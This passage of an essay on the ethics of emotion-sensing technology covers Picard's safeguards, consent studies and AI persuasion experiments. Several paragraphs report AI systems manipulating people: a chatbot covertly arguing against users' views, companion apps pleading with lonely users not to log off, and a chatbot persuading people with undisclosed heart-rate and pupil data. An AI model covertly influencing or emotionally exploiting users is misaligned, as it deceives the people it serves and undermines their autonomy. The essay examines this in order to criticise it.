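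*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested hidden influence on 3,160 people. Their chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

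This evidence suggests that slow, secret influence is less powerful than people might fear. But the comparison is limited, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and argued about policy, whereas Farina's recommender works on feelings. The large effect of the open conversation is not clearly manipulation, because people who know that someone is trying to persuade them can weigh the arguments and reject them.

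Hardly any of this evidence involves machines that sense emotion. Klein's program and Laura asked people how they felt. The farewell tactics required only that the user say goodbye. Some people in the ChatGPT study spoke to it aloud, so their tone of voice may have mattered, but neither its researchers nor the two persuasion teams were testing emotion recognition. A proper test of Farina's prediction would compare the same persuader with and without accurate readings of its target's emotions. The companion apps suggest that a company can manipulate people quite well even when it knows too little about them.

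### Affectiva and the advertisers

Picard's own company used emotion sensing in the service of persuasion. She founded Affectiva in 2009 with Rana el Kaliouby, a computer scientist at the Media Lab. Its software analysed webcam video of people's faces while they watched advertisements, and market researchers used the results to judge which advertisements worked. Picard had written in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 2000 that advertising already concentrated on manipulating emotion, so a critic could fairly ask how seriously she took her own warning.

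Affectiva responded to such concerns by requiring viewers to opt in before its software analysed their faces, and by refusing surveillance work. El Kaliouby has described turning down money from the investment arm of an intelligence agency. The founders say the company grew out of requests from the Media Lab's corporate sponsors, who wanted to use the technology themselves. Picard later left and turned to medical devices with Empatica.

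Opting in answers the privacy objection much better than the manipulation objection. Suppose 200 people agree to be filmed watching two versions of a commercial, and the advertiser then shows the more moving version to 20 million others. Those 20 million never agreed to any of this, though the readings from the 200 helped the advertiser influence what they would feel. But they all see the same commercial, they know it is a commercial, and it isn't adjusted to their reactions by camera. This is the ordinary mass persuasion that Picard had in mind in 1995, with better measurement, and it seems much less worrying than a companion that pleads with one lonely person not to log off.

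Picard's stake in Affectiva is a reason to scrutinize her reassurances, such as her "probably not" in 2000, more closely than her warnings. She published the warnings years before the company existed, and they could only have made its product harder to sell.

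## Picard's remedies: user control, consent and ethical contracts

Picard's first safeguard came from using videophones at Bell Labs in the 1980s, when she and her colleagues found that they wanted to see the picture of themselves that the other side was getting, as well as the person they were talking to. In the 1995 report, she proposed that a computer that infers someone's hidden emotional state should likewise show that person what it has inferred, which she called "affective symmetry". The user could ignore the display or turn it off, but Picard guessed that most people would leave it on.

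Symmetry protects people against secret readings and helps them notice wrong ones. If a piano pupil frowns in concentration and the computer tutor's screen shows "distress", the pupil knows that the tutor has misread him and slowed the lesson for that reason. Picard also thought the display would help people whose expressions are often misread, because other people may never give them precise enough feedback. She wanted any machine with emotional states of its own to show them too. If HAL had done this, its crew would have seen its fear in time.

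But seeing a reading doesn't let anyone stop it. A job candidate who sees "nervous" appear on the interviewer's screen may become more nervous, and she can't tell from the display what the interviewer will do with the reading.

### Withholding a signal and refusing an influence

Picard's proposal to let wearers choose which states to reveal goes further, because it lets them withhold a reading. Her group's "expression glasses" detected movements such as a frown through a small point of contact with the brow. In 2000, Picard argued that they offered more privacy than a camera, which also records who the person is. She thought it was good that wearers could still hide their confusion behind a poker face, which they could not do with a sensor on the palm.

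Matt Norwood fitted a coffee machine at the Media Lab with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon, and the system matched each tap to one of the machine's 31 operating states, such as "out of beans". The machine's designer could learn which states annoyed people without any bodily sensing, such as monitoring their pulse or faces.

The group's wearable music player measured the wearer's skin conductivity and learned which songs tended to calm or energise that person. The wearer could then ask for some jazz "to pep me up". The player would not select music to change the wearer's mood without a direct or indirect instruction. Picard concluded more generally that, ideally, affective systems should never impose anything on users who have not indicated that they want it.

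This rule addresses the worry about manipulation better than symmetry does, because the user sets the goal and the machine only chooses how to reach it. However, what counts as "indirect" is open to dispute. A streaming company could treat every skipped sad song as a request for cheerful ones. The program that soothed frustrated players in her group's experiment also offered sympathy that nobody had requested.

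Picard added that affective technology has probably failed if it annoys the user. But annoyance is a poor sign of manipulation, since flattery rarely annoys anyone. She also expected the technology to succeed best when it served users' needs, "under their control, and for their benefit". Affectiva, however, found customers in advertisers, who wanted the readings for their own benefit.

In their chapter on displays that adapt to emotion, she and Reynolds started from value-sensitive design, which treats human values as requirements a design must meet. Their three values, calmness, autonomy and informed consent, can conflict. A display that asks permission before every adjustment disturbs the user's calm, while one that dims the lights without asking when it detects stress preserves calm but takes a decision away from the user. The music player avoids most of this conflict because the wearer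 gives one instruction in advance.

### The laboratory's own rules

The MIT Media Lab's published policy for Picard's group turns some of these ideas into procedures. An MIT committee must approve every experiment on people, and participants can withdraw their consent at any time. They can also ask the researchers to alert them to anything the experiment may reveal about them, which resembles affective symmetry. The group also pledges to use "any reasonable means" to protect the privacy of people who use the systems it builds.

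| Measure | Harm it guards against |
|---|---|
| **Encryption and firewalls** | Outsiders intercept or steal the data |
| **Processing signals immediately, without storing sensitive data** | A record outlasts the trust in which someone gave it |
| **Keeping identity apart from emotional data** | Someone connects a leaked reading with a named person |
| **Sharing only with informed consent** | Others use the data for a purpose the person never accepted |
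| **Deletion on request (for participants in experiments)** | A person regrets taking part but cannot undo it |

Two of these measures conflict. The group can delete one participant's data only if somebody keeps a key linking names to records, and that key can leak. The policy's assurance that participants are always informed is also hard to reconcile with research on frustration, which may work only if people don't know that the researchers planned the delays.

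Most of the measures protect the data from outsiders or from later misuse. They offer much less protection from an operator who already has the data and wants to use them against the user. A companion app could encrypt all its data, store none of it and still use a lonely person's tone of voice to keep her talking.

### Design contractualism

In 2004, Reynolds and Picard proposed an ethical theory for designers in general. They started from the view that computers have no free will and largely carry out their designers' choices. Anyone who builds an emotion sensor has to decide which emotions it will detect, who may see the results and what they may do with them. Those are moral decisions that take effect in the finished product whether or not the designer states them.

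A person who comes across the product is therefore in a bargaining position, and can use or refuse it. If the contract is implicit, she has to try the product for a while and judge from her comfort or unease how well the designer's choices match her expectations. An explicit contract describes those choices in advance, so she can judge them sooner, sometimes without using the product.

Reynolds and Picard thought this was already happening and gave two main examples. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was an internet protocol that helped standardise and automate the acceptance or rejection of websites' privacy policies. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has a "social contract" that lists its developers' commitments to users. Someone who likes those commitments may choose such software and reject closed-source alternatives without trying them.

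P3P could spare people from reading every website's privacy policy, but it could not verify that a website followed its own. Debian publishes its source code, so outsiders can check at least some of its promises. An ordinary user has no comparable way to find out what a company does with emotion data on its servers.

The theory extends contractualism, a tradition in moral philosophy that requires moral principles to be justifiable to each person. A user's acceptance does not show that a product meets this standard, because people often accept terms they could reasonably reject when the alternative is worse. The theory also assumes that the system's user is the person it senses. When an employer buys a lie detector for job interviews, the employer bargains with the designer, and the candidate has no contract with either. Reynolds addressed such conflicts in the 2005 thesis on adversarial uses.

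### A questionnaire about imagined sensors

To test the effect of an explicit contract, Reynolds and Picard published an online questionnaire and recruited people through departmental email lists and community websites. They received 125 responses, but only 64 were complete and free of errors. These participants were 30 years old on average, and more than half had a postgraduate education. Random assignment put 33 in the control group and 31 in the contract group.

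Each participant read four scenarios about systems that recommended music or news, one each for joy, anger, sadness and excitement. In one scenario, a song excites someone listening at home. A camera reads the listener's face, a pressure-sensitive mouse detects muscle tension, and the computer sends the result to a website that recommends music by emotion.

The contract group also read a contract with each scenario. Under the contract, the website would use the emotion only for recommendations, and the data would be anonymous and visible only to users of the site. Participants were then asked to imagine that they had tried the system for a month and found that it behaved exactly as the contract required.

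The control group rated the effect on their privacy at 2.6 on average and the contract group at 3.4, on a scale from 1 ("completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"). The difference was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48) and statistically significant (F = 14.57, p = 0.0002). The contract group also tended to be more comfortable, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.08), and neither was the difference in willingness to use the system.

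The contract group got better terms as well as a contract, so either could explain its higher ratings. The control group knew nothing about who would see the data and could imagine the worst. Almost anyone would feel more respected by a system that is anonymous, limits its use of the data and has kept its promises for a month. A third group with an unattractive contract, under which the website sold readings to insurers, would have helped to separate the two explanations. Lower ratings in that group would have meant that people were responding to the terms, while higher ratings would have meant that merely having a contract reassured them, even when its terms gave them no reason to be.

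The published significance level is probably too favourable as well. Each person gave four privacy ratings, and someone who dislikes one emotion sensor will tend to dislike the next. The reported F value fits an analysis that treated all 256 ratings as independent, since 0.48² × (132 × 124 ÷ 256) is about 14.7. Reynolds and Picard did not publish a corrected figure, but a rough one can be calculated from their other numbers. If any two ratings by the same person have correlation r, that person's average has (1 + 3r) ÷ 4 times the variance of a single rating. Comparing the 64 personal averages then gives an F of about 14.7 ÷ (1 + 3r).

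| Correlation between one person's ratings (r) | Approximate F | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.06 |

The p-value for privacy would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05 unless r exceeded about 0.89, so the result is probably still significant, though by a much smaller margin than "p = 0.0002" suggests. With r at 0.5, the same correction would raise the p-value for comfort to roughly 0.28, which is too high to suggest a trend.

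Even with the contract, the average privacy rating stayed below the neutral point of 4. The study also found no effect on willingness to use the system, which is harder to reconcile with the theory that people accept or reject the contract by using or refusing a product. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. It also involved no sensors, and Reynolds and Picard acknowledged that people may not behave as they say they would. They wanted the next study to use real sensors.

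### When agreement means little

Consent protects people only if they can refuse. Greene's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* cites a 2019 British poll in which only 4 per cent approved of employers analysing candidates' faces to monitor mood and personality. If nearly all candidates still clicked "I agree", it would mainly be because they needed the job.

Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, surveyed 300 people chosen to represent American adults and 385 people from minority groups, including people with mental illness. Participants judged 56 scenarios in which an employer or healthcare provider inferred emotions from images or from speech and text. Their privacy judgements were generally unfavourable, even though every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality.

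Participants were clearly more favourable to readings used for workplace safety or group-level mental health support than to readings used for medical diagnosis by an employer. This supports the part of the ethical contract that states what the readings are for. Every scenario included consent, so the survey cannot show how much consent helped.

Employees may also lose the poker face that Picard wanted people to keep. Roemmich (2025), in *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI*, connects emotional surveillance with emotional labour, the work of showing the feelings a job demands. Workers can use this labour to protect their privacy, but surveillance also enforces the demand for it. An employee can keep her irritation private by hiding it from a camera all day, but doing so is extra work.

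People also agree to terms they don't understand. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tested this with 293 parents who had to decide whether their child could use a learning app that did not involve emotion data. Each parent saw the same policy in one of six designs, then took a six-question quiz and needed at least five correct answers to pass.

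Parents who saw the plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on it, and 17 per cent passed. In the three designs that let everyone consent whatever their score, 97.3 per cent of those who failed agreed, compared with 96.9 per cent of those who passed. Across all six designs, about 85 per cent of parents believed they understood the terms.

*Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* draws on the work of the philosopher Onora O'Neill to offer consent as a plausible way to prevent manipulation and coercion. Consent requires a small amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. An app meant to reduce drinking, for example, would explain clearly which behaviour it is designed to bring about.

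Ma and colleagues found that better presentation may help to a limited extent. A short slide summary after the full policy produced the highest pass rate, 42 per cent, though its advantage over plain text was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. More demanding designs also annoyed people, which illustrates the conflict between calmness and informed consent. Only 17 per cent of parents who saw the plain text found the time a burden, compared with 44 per cent of those who had to page through sections with explanations and retake the quiz if they failed.

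Bystanders never see the notice. If only one of the two people in Picard's 1995 scene wore a device, and it analyzed the other person's voice for nervousness, the wearer's consent would not protect that person.

### The twelve guidelines of 2021

Picard later helped write safeguards that cover several of these cases. *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes twelve guidelines in four groups. Seven of its nine authors worked at Microsoft, and the other two were Picard and Gretchen Greene.

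| Group | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| **Communication** | Don't treat predictions as the truth about someone's feelings; describe the system in specific language; explain its purpose and limits |
| **Consent** | Get users and bystanders to opt in before any measurement; make sure they understand; let them refuse without losing important opportunities |
| **Calibration** | Train on data that represent the people concerned; allow for differences between them; let users correct and customise the system |
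| **Contingency** | Let people review and delete their data; provide channels for feedback; detect when conditions differ from those in training |

The consent guidelines are much stricter than the 2004 contract. Under them, people should be able to describe in their own words what they are agreeing to, which most of the parents in the privacy-policy experiment probably could not have done. The guidelines also recommend treating emotional data as "private by default", for the person's own use and reflection.

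The later advice on affective symmetry is more cautious than Picard's original proposal. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a stress-management program could show the user the change its sensor detected in her physiology and leave her to interpret it, without displaying the word "stressed".

They admit that the requirement of free choice is hard to meet in some uses, such as hiring and detecting cheating, where designers cannot easily guarantee a fair balance of power. They suggest changing the purpose, for example by using emotion recognition to help interviewers conduct better interviews. This might reduce the harm from a wrong reading, but the candidate would still find it hard to refuse the sensor. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work deals with the problem more directly, because employers cannot avoid the ban by getting employees' consent.

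### Telling people about a sensor that is really there

Reynolds and Picard asked for a study with real sensors. More than twenty years later, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people find out about the sensing in *Sensed but Not Told*. Their experiment also comes close to testing Farina's prediction.

Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their own opinions. The chatbot received the measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, in only two of the four conversations. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

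| | Without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasiveness before disclosure (1 to 7)** | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| **Conversations that moved the person towards the chatbot's view (before and after disclosure)** | 12 of 46 | 25 of 47 |

After disclosure, people found the chatbot less persuasive, and the advantage from sensing shrank from 1.42 points to a statistically insignificant 0.33. But Wei and colleagues found no matching change in how far people's opinions moved. People may have become more critical of the chatbot but stayed just as open to persuasion. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

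The experiment had 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a real protective effect. Disclosure also always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity might explain the lower ratings. The result also does not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. When given the signals and instructions, it asked fewer questions and made more statements, and that style may have been more persuasive. Giving it another person's heart rate would help distinguish between these explanations.

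Wei and colleagues recommend an indicator that always shows when a system is using bodily data, and an audit trail of the signals the model received. They want the indicator to show where the data go, whereas Picard's symmetry would display the inferred emotion. They also call for a mode without sensing, which would remove both the signals and the instructions to act on them but keep the rest of the service available. Neither their study nor the one with parents tested a consent notice for emotion data, because the headset wearers learned about the sensing but could not switch it off.
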